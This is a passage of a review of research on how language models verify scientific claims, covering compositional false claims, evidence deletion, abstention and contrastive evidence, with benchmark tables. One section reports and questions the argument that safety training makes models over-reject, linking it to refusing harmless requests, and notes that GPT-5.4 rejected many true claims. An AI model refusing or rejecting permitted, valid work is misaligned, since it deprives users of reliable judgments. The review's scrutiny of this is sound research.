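5. Carry the change through to a new claim that still sounds plausible beside the source.

In one example, the five facts are entry rules for a breast cancer trial: patients must have primary invasive breast cancer, have a tumor larger than 2 centimeters, have too much of a protein called HER2, have had no earlier treatment, and be Japanese women. One combination of these facts is that the trial admits Japanese women with primary invasive breast cancer. GPT-5-mini changed this to say that the trial admits women of any nationality. The resulting claim is that women with HER2-positive invasive cancer and a tumor of the required size can enroll regardless of their geographic or ethnic background.

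A model that uses the shortcut finds the disease and the tumor size in the entry rules and accepts the claim. A model that checks the full claim also looks for support for "regardless of their background", finds the rule about Japanese women and rejects the claim.

In this example, though, the line restricting the trial to Japanese women is enough by itself to refute the claim. The formal definition of a compositionally infeasible claim allows this, but the instructions to GPT-5-mini forbade any claim that a single sentence could refute. A model that accepts this claim has overlooked a detail, which is a different failure from being unable to reason across several facts.

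A second published example is doubtful for another reason. It comes from a table comparing ways for a model to focus on parts of an image while answering questions about it. The true conclusion is that a version using a method called TVmax has the highest accuracy. The corrupted one is that versions using TVmax consistently do best in all settings. The table covers three settings. When models received the image alone, the two TVmax versions scored 66.17 and 66.11, and the others 65.97 and 65.94. When models received the image together with boxes drawn around objects, TVmax led 69.28 to 69.17. For the boxes alone, the table has no TVmax score. The "false" conclusion is therefore right in both settings where the table allows a comparison, and a model that accepted it would have made a fairly small mistake.

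One of the researchers checked every generated claim and discarded any that were ambiguous or accidentally true, leaving 84 to 87 percent. The checker could see which statement GPT-5-mini had corrupted, which makes a flaw easier to recognize but also makes it easier to agree that the claim is flawed. Nobody measured how well people do without that help, so it is hard to know what a careful reader would score.

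### Results on three datasets

The true claims and the ordinary false ones came from three existing tests:

- **NLI4CT** contains 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials. Four experts wrote true statements and then rewrote them to be false. Liu and colleagues took their ordinary false claims from a later version, described in *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), which adds controlled alterations of the original statements.
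- **SciTab** contains 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers. InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, reversed the true claims with as few edits as possible, and people checked the results.
- **SciVer** contains 3,000 claims about computer science papers, including their charts and tables. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SCIVER*, had graduate students write the true claims and add factual errors to make the false ones. Liu and colleagues used only claims that a single chart can settle.

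Each dataset had about 200 claims of each kind. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model rejected, first for ordinary false claims and then for those with a false detail.

| Model | NLI4CT | SciTab | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
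| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Every score fell. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop in the table, 26.7 points on SciVer, even though it had one of the best overall scores on the ordinary claims.

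The smaller drops are less certain. Liu and colleagues give the sampling uncertainty as 3 points, but that is roughly one standard error for a single score. With 200 claims of each kind and scores near 90 percent, the 95 percent margin on the difference between two scores is about 6 points, so GPT-5.4's drops of 5.4, 2.0 and 4.8 points could each be due to chance. Averaged over the three datasets, its drop is about 4 points with a margin of about 3, so the effect is probably real but small. Gemini 3.0 Flash's drops are far outside the margin on all three datasets.

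The published SciVer scores may include 33 claims that failed the human check. GPT-5-mini generated 213 claims, and 180 passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 83.1 percent fits 177 correct out of 213, but it can't come from 180 claims, since 149 correct answers would give 82.8 percent and 150 would give 83.3. Six of the eight scores fit 213 claims, and only two fit 180. Accepting all 33 rejected claims would lower a model's score by at most about 15 points, which can't explain all of Gemini 3.0 Flash's drop but could explain most or all of the drops of several other models.

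### Is the shortcut the default?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the drops that models check only the most prominent part of a claim by default. A model that always did this would score zero on claims whose only fault is a false detail, because it would accept them all, but the lowest score in the table is 50.7 percent.

A rough calculation shows how often a model would have to take the shortcut to produce these results. Suppose it takes the shortcut on a share q of claims and is as accurate on the rest as on ordinary false claims. Its score on claims with a false detail is then (1 − q) times its score on ordinary false claims. For Gemini 3.0 Flash on SciVer, q = 1 − 60.6/87.3, or about 31 percent. For GPT-5.4 it is about 5 percent. On this estimate, even the most affected model takes the shortcut on fewer than a third of the claims, so the shortcut is not its usual method.

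The drop could also occur because models try to check every part of a claim but make more mistakes when a check takes several steps. Extra steps seemed to reduce accuracy in the original SciVer tests by Wang and colleagues, where o4-mini was right on 85.0 percent of claims that needed one piece of information, 77.6 percent of those that needed a chain of inferences and 67.6 percent of those that also needed specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary claims from the easiest group and designed the new ones to require combining evidence. The new claims therefore differ from the ordinary ones both in where the error is and in how much reasoning it takes to find. Claims with a false detail that a reader could check at a glance would separate the two explanations. The example about Japanese women is such a claim, but the results aren't broken down by type.

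Independent work suggests that the shortcut exists. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system that splits long statements into smaller claims before checking them. One recurring error was failing to split a statement with several parts, then accepting the whole statement on evidence for only some of those parts.

The new claims tend to be longer, but length probably doesn't explain the results. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer and more formal style, models rejected them about as often as before. To check whether GPT-5-mini had an advantage or disadvantage with claims it had written itself, they had Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 of the new claims per dataset. GPT-5-mini's score stayed at 86 percent on NLI4CT, fell from 82 to 74 on SciTab and rose from 66 to 78 on SciVer. With 50 claims, changes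 of this size may well be chance. In any case, rewording removes only GPT-5-mini's style. The errors are still ones that GPT-5-mini produced and judged plausible, and a different generator might have produced errors that other models miss.

Liu and colleagues also tested true claims with the same layered structure, and models on average accepted these more often than ordinary true claims. Models therefore accepted layered claims more often whether the claims were true or false. The shortcut would produce this pattern if the main points of layered claims are easy to confirm, but so would anything else that makes such claims sound trustworthy.

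### Finding the facts or combining them

A model might miss a false detail because it never finds the relevant facts, or because it finds them and doesn't see what they imply together. To separate these possibilities, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models parts of the true reasoning behind each claim, in addition to the source:

| Added to the source | Effect on claims with a false detail |
|---|---|
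| The separate facts | No consistent gain: level on NLI4CT, slightly better on SciTab, worse on SciVer |
| The facts and their combinations | Some gain on all three datasets |
| The facts, combinations and conclusions | Close to a perfect score on NLI4CT and SciTab, back to the starting level on SciVer |

They conclude that the models have the facts but can't combine them. The first row is good evidence that finding the facts isn't the main difficulty. On SciVer, they suspect that written descriptions interfere with reading the chart.

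The other two rows are weaker evidence because the additions can give the answer away. Each false claim was made by corrupting a true combination or conclusion, and the model now receives the original version. In the breast cancer example, the true combination states that only Japanese women are eligible. The model can then reject the claim just by comparing two sentences, so its success doesn't show why it failed before.

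Even if models have trouble combining facts, the cause may be that they reason too little before answering. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a model to combine facts it already knows, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to limits on the model's computation while it answers, rather than to a permanent inability. Liu and colleagues' prompts asked for only a brief explanation with each verdict.

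However, the difference persisted on all three datasets when they tested Qwen3, a family of open models, in a mode that reasons at length before answering. Larger versions did better on the harder claims, but even the largest one tested, with 32 billion parameters, rejected 93.6 percent of ordinary false claims on NLI4CT and only 73.4 percent of those with a false detail.

For the smallest models, the size of the difference depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. With no randomness, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5 percent of ordinary false claims on SciTab and 27 percent of the harder ones. At a temperature of 1, the difference vanished. Liu and colleagues consider a temperature of 1 unreliable for small models and used 0.6 for the main comparison. They ran all the commercial models at 1 and reported no similar check of how temperature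 affected them.

### Stricter instructions and the ROC curve

If a model's only problem is that its standard is too lax, telling it to be stricter should help. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five different prompts. The ordinary one asked whether the evidence supports the claim. A strict prompt told the model to reject a claim if any part lacked support, and a permissive one told it not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing. The last two repeated the strict and permissive rules but told the model to split the claim into its smallest parts first.

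The comparison used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a graph that separates how well a verifier distinguishes true claims from false ones and how readily it accepts claims in general. Each way of running a verifier gives one point. Its height is the share of true claims accepted, and its distance to the right is the share of false claims accepted. A perfect verifier is in the top left corner because it accepts all the true claims and none of the false ones. A verifier that guesses is on the diagonal because it accepts the same share of each.

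Suppose a verifier scores how well the evidence supports each claim and accepts every claim above some threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more false claims but also more true ones. On a graph with the share of true claims accepted on the vertical axis and the share of false claims accepted on the horizontal axis, this moves the verifier down and to the left along a curve. A verifier that is better at distinguishing true claims from false ones has a curve closer to the top left corner.

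Stricter prompts led Gemini 3.0 Flash to catch more of the false details but also to reject more true claims, and the five prompts appear to lie on a single trade-off curve. The model accepted the most claims under the permissive prompt with splitting, followed by the plain permissive, ordinary, strict, and strict-with-splitting prompts. Even the strictest prompt didn't raise the model's score on the harder claims to its score on ordinary false ones. This is the study's most practically useful result, because a user who tells a model to check every part may assume that doing so only reduces errors.

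Training had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on examples of these claims, it became more likely to reject claims in general, but its reasoning did not improve.

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve as Gemini 3.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that differences between model families come from the threshold, not the ability to reason. That may be right for these two models, but the main results don't support it for all eight. The table gives the two coordinates of the ROC graph for four of the eight, using the claims with a false detail as the false claims.

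| Model | NLI4CT: true accepted / false accepted | SciTab: true / false | SciVer: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 / 11.3 | 75.5 / 9.0 | 55.9 / 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 / 13.8 | 75.0 / 10.5 | 52.6 / 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 / 26.1 | 87.0 / 26.0 | 75.6 / 39.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 / 26.6 | 58.5 / 33.0 | 66.7 / 49.3 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash accepts more true claims than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also more false ones, as it would if it had a lower threshold for accepting claims. GPT-4o-mini accepts fewer true claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash and at least as many false ones on every dataset. On SciTab, its acceptance rate is 28.5 points lower for true claims and 7 points higher for false ones. A different threshold can't explain this, because it would move both rates in the same direction, so GPT-4o-mini is worse at telling true claims from false ones.

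GPT-5.4 rejected 44 percent of the true claims on SciVer, so its small drops on claims with false details come partly from rejecting so many claims overall. Rejecting so many true claims is a serious fault for a reader who wants to know which of a paper's claims to trust.

### Why Claude's scores fell less

The two Claude models lost only 3 points on SciTab and about 5 or 6 on NLI4CT. Liu and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which can make a model refuse harmless requests and, they argue, has made Claude too ready to reject claims. They infer this from the low share of true claims that the Claude models accepted, and no experiment in the study varied safety training. GPT-5.4 had much the same results. Rejecting a claim about a chart is also quite different from refusing to answer a question.

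Another of their experiments suggests a different cause. They had a language model read the explanations that three models gave for their verdicts on NLI4CT and score from 0 to 100 how thoroughly each model had checked the parts of the claim. For claims with a false detail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 89.2, GPT-5-mini 88.0 and Gemini 3.0 Flash 84.9. These scores suggest that Claude did better at least partly because it checked more, but they may not be very reliable. When a person scored 50 of the explanations, the rank correlation with the automatic scores was only about 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

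Caution also does not appear to be a stable trait of Claude models. In the *DeepSciVerify* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overconfident and GPT-5.4 was cautious. The newer Claude version and the third label may explain some of the difference, but if safety training made Claude models cautious in general, Claude should have been cautious in these experiments too.

### Newer models and real distortions

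No published results appear to cover these claims for models released after GPT-5.4. The latest related results come from SciClaimEval, the competition on tables and figures. Its final report, *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the best system's score as 98.1 percent of pairs correct. The top six systems all exploited the pairing of each claim with one supporting and one altered version of the evidence. The best system that judged each version separately scored 24.3 points lower. Some of that gap may come from flaws in the test, since Bao and colleagues examined their system's remaining errors and attributed most of them to wrong labels or to changes that were not visible in the image.

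The 84 false health claims in *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) are closer to those of Liu and colleagues, because each cites a real study but overstates or misreads it. Experts at Health Feedback, a fact-checking site, had explained what was wrong with each claim. The paper tested four models, which could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". The table shows how often they chose "incorrect", the expected answer.

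| Model | No study supplied | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 32.5 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 19.8 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.0 | Not tested | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 39.7 | 73.4 |

All four models rejected more of the claims without the study than with it. The shortcut would produce this pattern, because a genuine study usually supports some part of the claim that misuses it. With the full study and the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 39 percent of the claims as correct, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5, which is further evidence against a general tendency of Claude models to reject claims. But the expert reviews are public, so the models may have memorized some of the answers, and they would have been most likely to rely on memory when they had no study to read.

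The detailed prompt more than doubled GPT-5's rate of correct rejections. It is unclear whether the prompt made GPT-5 a better judge, because the test contains no true claims. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100 percent, so the prompt could have raised GPT-5's score just by making it more likely to reject any claim.

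## Removing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

Deleting the sentences that justify a verdict can show whether a model uses the evidence or guesses from plausibility. Once the sentences reporting longer lives are gone from the rapamycin abstract, the claim that the drug slows aging should get the label "not enough information". A model that still answers "supported" must be basing its answer on something else.

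*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) cut information from the evidence and compared models' reactions with people's judgments of whether the rest was enough. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) removed or replaced the texts that came with science questions, and none of the six models tested consistently declined to answer when it should have. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, by Deng, Cao and colleagues, deleted evidence repeatedly and has the most detailed results for claim verification.

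### Four rounds of deletion

Deng and colleagues gave a model a claim and a text and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justify it. They then deleted the sentences the model cited, asked about the same claim again, and repeated this for four rounds.

The test used only claims labeled "supported" or "refuted", and still scored the model against those labels after the evidence was removed. A model that correctly switches to "not enough information" is therefore marked wrong, so an ideal verifier's accuracy starts high and drops to zero.

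Let a₀ be the accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ the accuracy after r deletions. The three measures are:

- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀, the share of the starting accuracy that the model loses after the first deletion.
- End-State Retention = 1 − a₄/a₀, the share it has lost after the fourth.
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4, which is high if average accuracy after the deletions is low.

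On all three, a higher score means the verdicts followed the evidence more closely. The name "End-State Retention" is misleading, because a score of 100 percent means the model retained none of its accuracy. Ideal Offset ignores the starting accuracy, so a model that is often wrong from the beginning gets a better score.

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, started with an accuracy of 82.66 percent on SciFact and had an Immediate Sensitivity of 47.72. Its accuracy after the first deletion was therefore 82.66 × (1 − 0.4772), or about 43 percent. Its End-State Retention was 93.25, so its accuracy after the fourth deletion was 82.66 × (1 − 0.9325), or less than 6 percent. The same arithmetic gives the later accuracies for the other models.

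| Model | Accuracy at start | After first deletion | After fourth | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7 | 43.2 | 5.6 | 47.72 | 93.25 | 76.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 31.0 | 0.8 | 62.84 | 99.07 | 87.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.3 | 20.2 | 0.1 | 73.56 | 99.83 | 92.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.4 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 76.26 | 97.81 | 92.05 |

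The models rarely switched to the opposite verdict, which would also lower accuracy and would suggest guessing. Llama did it most often, in about 3 percent of cases on SciFact, so most of the lost accuracy must come from answers of "not enough information".

### When keeping the verdict is correct

Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence they receive. The SciFact results don't support this well, because an abstract often contains more evidence than the model cites.

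Wadden and colleagues found that 443 of SciFact's 995 evidence abstracts (45 percent) have at least two rationales, and 153 have three. The rationales don't overlap, so if researchers delete the one a model cites, another still justifies the original verdict, and a careful reader would reach the same verdict.

A perfect reader who used no stored knowledge and cited one rationale at a time would still find evidence in 45 percent of the abstracts after the first deletion, 15 percent after the second and none after the third. This reader would score 55 on Immediate Sensitivity, 100 on End-State Retention and 85 on Ideal Offset. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Gemini scored higher on Immediate Sensitivity and Ideal Offset, and came within about 2 points on End-State Retention. Only Llama fell clearly short, by about 8 points on each of the first two.

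The comparison is rough, since a model that cites several rationales at once leaves less evidence behind and should abandon its verdict sooner. But it is fairly close, because the imaginary reader would cite about 60 percent of the sentences that SciFact's annotators marked, and the four models cited between 63 and 75 percent. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence may let a model keep a correct verdict.

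The last round is more informative than the first because little evidence should remain by then. Removing evidence doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a model that relied mainly on that knowledge would keep its verdicts to the end. On SciFact, these models had changed nearly all of their verdicts by the last round.

That doesn't prove that the models read carefully, because four deletions may leave little of a short abstract, and a model could answer "not enough information" just because the text looks thin. Deleting the same number of irrelevant sentences would test this. The 2022 experiment included a similar check, counting it as an error if a model found the evidence insufficient when only unrelated information had been removed.

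The conclusion about stored knowledge fits the results on FEVER better. After four deletions, Llama was still right on about 27 percent of the FEVER claims and GPT-4o-mini on 19 percent. Even without Wikipedia, a model should be able to confirm one of these claims, that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. But Gemini and Qwen were right on less than 4 percent by the end, so the models differed greatly even on familiar facts.

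The procedure itself can also make a verdict persist. In later rounds, models often cited sentences that didn't exist. When that happens, there is nothing to delete, so the model receives the same text again and will probably repeat its verdict.

Deng and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs of stored knowledge. They compared the neurons that were most active when a model checked claims against evidence with those most active when it used only general knowledge, and found that 73.3 percent were the same. They attribute the neurons specific to the general-knowledge condition to stored knowledge, but the two prompts also differ in length and instructions, which would change the activity anyway. They also tracked the model's internal state just before it answered. As they deleted evidence, this state moved toward the model's state with no evidence, but on SciFact the similarity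 in direction rose only from 0.427 to 0.456. Even a model that relied only on the evidence might show some of this movement, because each deletion makes the input more like a prompt without evidence.

### Training a model to give up its verdict

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER in several ways, then tested it on SciFact without further training. In ordinary fine-tuning, each claim came with its evidence and the correct label. In their own method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), each claim appeared twice. One copy had the full text, and the target was the correct label with its evidence sentences. The other copy had those sentences removed, and the target was "not enough information". An intermediate version used only the full texts.

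| Training | Accuracy at start | After first deletion | After fourth | Immediate Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 43.2 | 5.6 | 47.72 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.04 | 81.2 | 76.2 | 9.77 |
| Full texts, no deletions | 91.07 | 78.0 | 71.5 | 14.35 |
| REAL | 89.39 | 7.0 | 0 | 92.19 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and REAL would look nearly the same on a normal leaderboard. Their published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 773 claim-abstract pairs, which would mean that one model got only five more pairs right than the other. After a single deletion of evidence, one model was still right on 81 percent of the pairs and the other on 7 percent. No other result so far shows as clearly that models with similar accuracy can differ in how sensitive they are to evidence.

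Deng and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning lets a model preserve its verdicts through stored knowledge. A simpler explanation seems to be that fine-tuning trained the model out of answering "not enough information". The team left out all claims with that label, so every training claim was labelled either supported or refuted. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model could indicate that evidence was missing, and by the last round it nearly always did.

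Leftover evidence can't be the main reason for the low sensitivity. It might explain the result for the ordinarily fine-tuned model, which cited only 43 percent of the marked sentences and so left much of the evidence in place. But the version trained on full texts cited 75 percent and still hardly changed its verdicts.

A model also needs little knowledge to keep a high score when it chooses between only two answers. After four deletions, the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 76 percent, only ten points above the 66 percent it would get by always answering "supported". Those ten points could come from stored knowledge, clues in the wording or evidence that the deletions missed.

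REAL changes what a model does when its evidence is removed, but it is unclear whether the paired examples are necessary. A fairer comparison would be ordinary fine-tuning with some "not enough information" examples added, such as claims shown with related texts that neither support nor refute them. ParagraphJoint, one of the early SciFact systems, was trained on many such examples.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines how the construction of such examples limits what a verifier can be said to have learned. In REAL, every example of missing evidence, in both training and testing, is made by deleting text. The model may therefore have learned to recognize signs of deletion, such as a pronoun that no longer refers to anything. Intact abstracts that leave a claim open would be a harder test. SciFact's public data includes 416 claims paired with such abstracts, which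 are among those that Deng and colleagues excluded.

Deletion creates a problem in training too, because a text may still contain evidence that no annotator marked. The model would then learn to ignore good evidence. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues had three other language models search for additional evidence sentences and kept those that a majority found. Without this step, Immediate Sensitivity on SciFact was about the same (92.79), but the model gave the right label and cited at least one marked sentence in 67 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for the full method.

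REAL can also make a model answer "not enough information" too often. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, the ordinarily fine-tuned model started at 84.5 percent accuracy and the REAL model at 74.9 percent. Every claim in this test had a definite label, so answers of "not enough information" probably account for much of the gap. The evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and a model trained to notice missing context may reject it too readily. Deng and colleagues state that the method does not reduce accuracy, which is nearly right for SciFact but not for Climate-FEVER.

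### Students and models, from memory and with an abstract

In a December 2025 workshop paper, *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues compared models' prior knowledge with their reading comprehension. Their dataset, MSVEC2, contains 138 claims from fact-checking websites and science news, nearly half of them about health. In the first task, participants used only prior knowledge to decide whether a claim was true. In the second, they received an abstract and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.

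Twenty-three college students and five language models did both tasks. The students were not allowed to look anything up, and all the models worked zero-shot. The table shows accuracy on the first task and F1 for each label on the second.

| | Accuracy from memory | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 71 | 66 | 53 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 64 | 43 | 52 |
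| GPT-4 | 84 | 87 | 61 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 76 | 55 | 64 |
| o1 | 81 | 59 | 60 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 62 | 49 | 69 |

From memory, GPT-4o beat the students by 19 points. With an abstract to judge, its average F1 over the three labels was 65 and theirs was 62. GPT-3.5 led the students by 14 points from memory and trailed them by 9 with an abstract. A model can evidently know a great deal about science and still be mediocre at judging what a particular text shows. (The lead from memory may itself be partly recall of the published fact checks.)

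The accuracy figures warrant some caution. The share of true claims implied by each participant's precision and recall is about 29 percent for GPT-4 and 45 percent for o1, although both should have judged the same claims and 54 percent of the dataset is true. A safer measure is the average of the share of true claims and the share of false claims that each participant recognized. By that measure, the students scored about 70 percent and the models between 80 and 90, so the models still lead.

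GPT-4o correctly identified 67 percent of the claims that the abstract left open, compared with 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 91 percent for o1. In the other third of these cases, GPT-4o gave a verdict that the abstract didn't justify, perhaps because it answered from stored knowledge or misread the abstract. Checking whether these verdicts usually matched the truth of the claim would help separate the two explanations, but Curtis and colleagues don't report this.

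The instructions were at least partly at fault. After a single worked example with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o recognized 94 percent of the open cases, and its average F1 rose to 79. o1 achieved its high rate on the open cases while recognizing only 43 percent of the supported claims.

### Abstaining when evidence is missing

Deleting evidence shortens the text, a problem that a test can avoid by replacing the evidence instead. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 general claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. They paired each claim with two packets of the same size. One mixed the annotated evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics, and the other contained only passages written for other claims.

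With the evidence present, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave a definite verdict on 203 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter version did so on 146. Without it, those numbers fell to 43 and 21. Both models abstained on the great majority of claims when the evidence was missing, which suggests that their verdicts do not come mainly from stored knowledge. The verdicts they still gave agreed with the fact-checkers in 27 of the 43 cases and 17 of the 21. The models probably recalled some of these answers, but they may have based others on passages written for different claims.

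A model can also reach a verdict without evidence by misreading a passage. In a more elaborate setup, copies of the 9-billion-parameter model proposed evidence and another copy checked it. Given the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals," this system cited a passage about a prank website called React 365 and declared the claim refuted. The passage came from an unrelated news story and shared only the number with the claim.

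The larger model looks better in the test without evidence, but it was more reluctant to decide when it had the evidence. It answered "not enough information" for 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of these claims named two men who were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, and the smaller model accepted the claim anyway. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models differed mainly in how readily they decided, not in how well they could tell whether evidence was present. Larger models aren't always more reluctant to decide. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of question answering in which large models tended to answer when the text was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

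Instructions make a large difference to newer models too. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions with texts that didn't justify any answer. It abstained on 5 percent of them with a plain prompt and on 39 percent with a prompt that encouraged abstention. But on FEVER, the second prompt raised the share of abstentions from 32 to 84 percent and lowered accuracy from 63 to 40 percent.

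Nguyen and colleagues' method checks whether an answer depends on familiar names. It creates three different versions of the question and text, replacing the names of people, places and organizations with invented ones. If the text determines the answer, the answer should change along with the names. If too few of the three answers change, the system abstains. With this method, GPT-5.1 abstained on 70 percent of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on FEVER rose slightly, to 65.5 percent. The method resembles the test with an invented drug name, but Nguyen and colleagues use theirs to decide when a system should answer.

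Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, based abstention on the strength of the evidence. Their system processes a scientific claim in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true and marks the critical ones.
2. A version of DeBERTa compares each condition with each evidence sentence and estimates how likely the sentence is to support or contradict it.
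3. If any critical condition is contradicted, the verdict is "refuted". If all of them are supported, it is "supported". Otherwise it is "not enough information".
4. For each critical condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support. The largest gap, in either direction, is its confidence, and it withholds the verdict if this is too low.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tried six language models in the first step, from the small FLAN-T5 to GPT-5.2, and accuracy on SciFact ranged only from 39.5 to 40.5 percent. They infer that deciding when to abstain matters more than the choice of model. But the language models only wrote the conditions, and the same DeBERTa model judged the evidence every time, so similar scores are to be expected.

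The SciFact scores also suggest a problem with the sample. With the evidence check switched off, the system defaulted to "not enough information" and scored 100 percent. A version that had to give a definite verdict every time scored zero. Both results make sense if every claim in the sample was labelled "not enough information", and the published macro-F1 scores fit this exactly. In that case, 40 percent accuracy means the system gave unjustified verdicts on 60 percent of the claims. It is also possible that the real labels failed to load, since the researchers say they used the evidence sentences marked in SciFact, and claims labelled "not enough information" don't have any.

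The benefit of withholding answers was also uneven. On SciFact, dropping the least confident fifth of answers lowered the error rate with GPT-5.2 from 60.5 to 50.6 percent. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, the same step raised the error rate for all six models. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 51.5 to 56 percent because the answers the system withheld were right more often than the ones it kept.

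## Reversing the evidence and keeping the claim

Reversing the evidence, unlike deleting it, keeps the text about the same length. Suppose someone edits the abstract by Bjedov and colleagues to report that rapamycin shortens the flies' lives, and changes nothing else. The original abstract supports the claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies" and the edited one refutes it, so a model that reads the abstract has to change its verdict. Researchers call such a pair of nearly identical texts contrastive evidence.

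### Why guessing from the claim stops working

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a large dataset on this principle from the edit history of Wikipedia. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found about 107,000 in which the edit had changed a fact. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each of these edits, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. For example, in an article on spaying, an editor replaced the statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with a statement that this idea is a superstition.

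| Claim | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Spayed animals gain weight. | Supported | Refuted |
| Weight gain in spayed animals is a superstitious myth. | Refuted | Supported |

A model given only the claim can't do better than chance on such a set. Let p be the probability that it answers "supported" to the first claim. Because the model isn't given the evidence sentence, p is the same in both columns. It is right with probability p in one column and 1 − p in the other, which averages to one half. This holds whether p comes from a clue in the wording or from stored knowledge, so the design rules out both explanations, which a claim-only test can't distinguish. Guessing from the evidence alone doesn't help either, because each sentence supports one claim and refutes the other.

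The proof requires every claim to be paired with one sentence that supports it and one that refutes it. This holds for about a third of the VitaminC dataset, the part for which annotators edited sentences from the Wikipedia dataset FEVER. In the rest of the dataset, some edits only added or removed a fact, so the second sentence may neither support nor refute the claim. A model trained on only the claims from this larger part reached 50 percent accuracy, the same as always answering "supported". An earlier claim-only model had reached 61.7 percent on FEVER.

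Schuster and colleagues also used contrastive pairs to test a small language model trained on FEVER. It was right on 95.1 percent of FEVER's test items, but when they reversed the evidence, it changed its verdict only 56 percent of the time. After training on both datasets, it changed its verdict 86 percent of the time, and its FEVER accuracy was 94.2 percent. As with the models trained on deleted evidence, models with nearly equal accuracy differed greatly in how sensitive they were to the evidence.

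### Published claims with altered tables and figures

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to scientific papers in *SciClaimEval*, the dataset behind the competition on tables and figures described earlier. They collected 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, and used software to find sentences in paragraphs that mention a table or figure. Eleven graduate students and researchers checked whether the table or figure supported each sentence. If it did, they altered the evidence until it no longer supported the sentence. For tables they mostly changed the numbers in cells, and for figures they most often swapped the legend labels. One annotator added fake data points to a plot.

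The refuted claims therefore keep the wording that scientists published. For 88 of the 876 supported claims, the annotators found no alteration that was both logical and challenging, so those claims appear only once.

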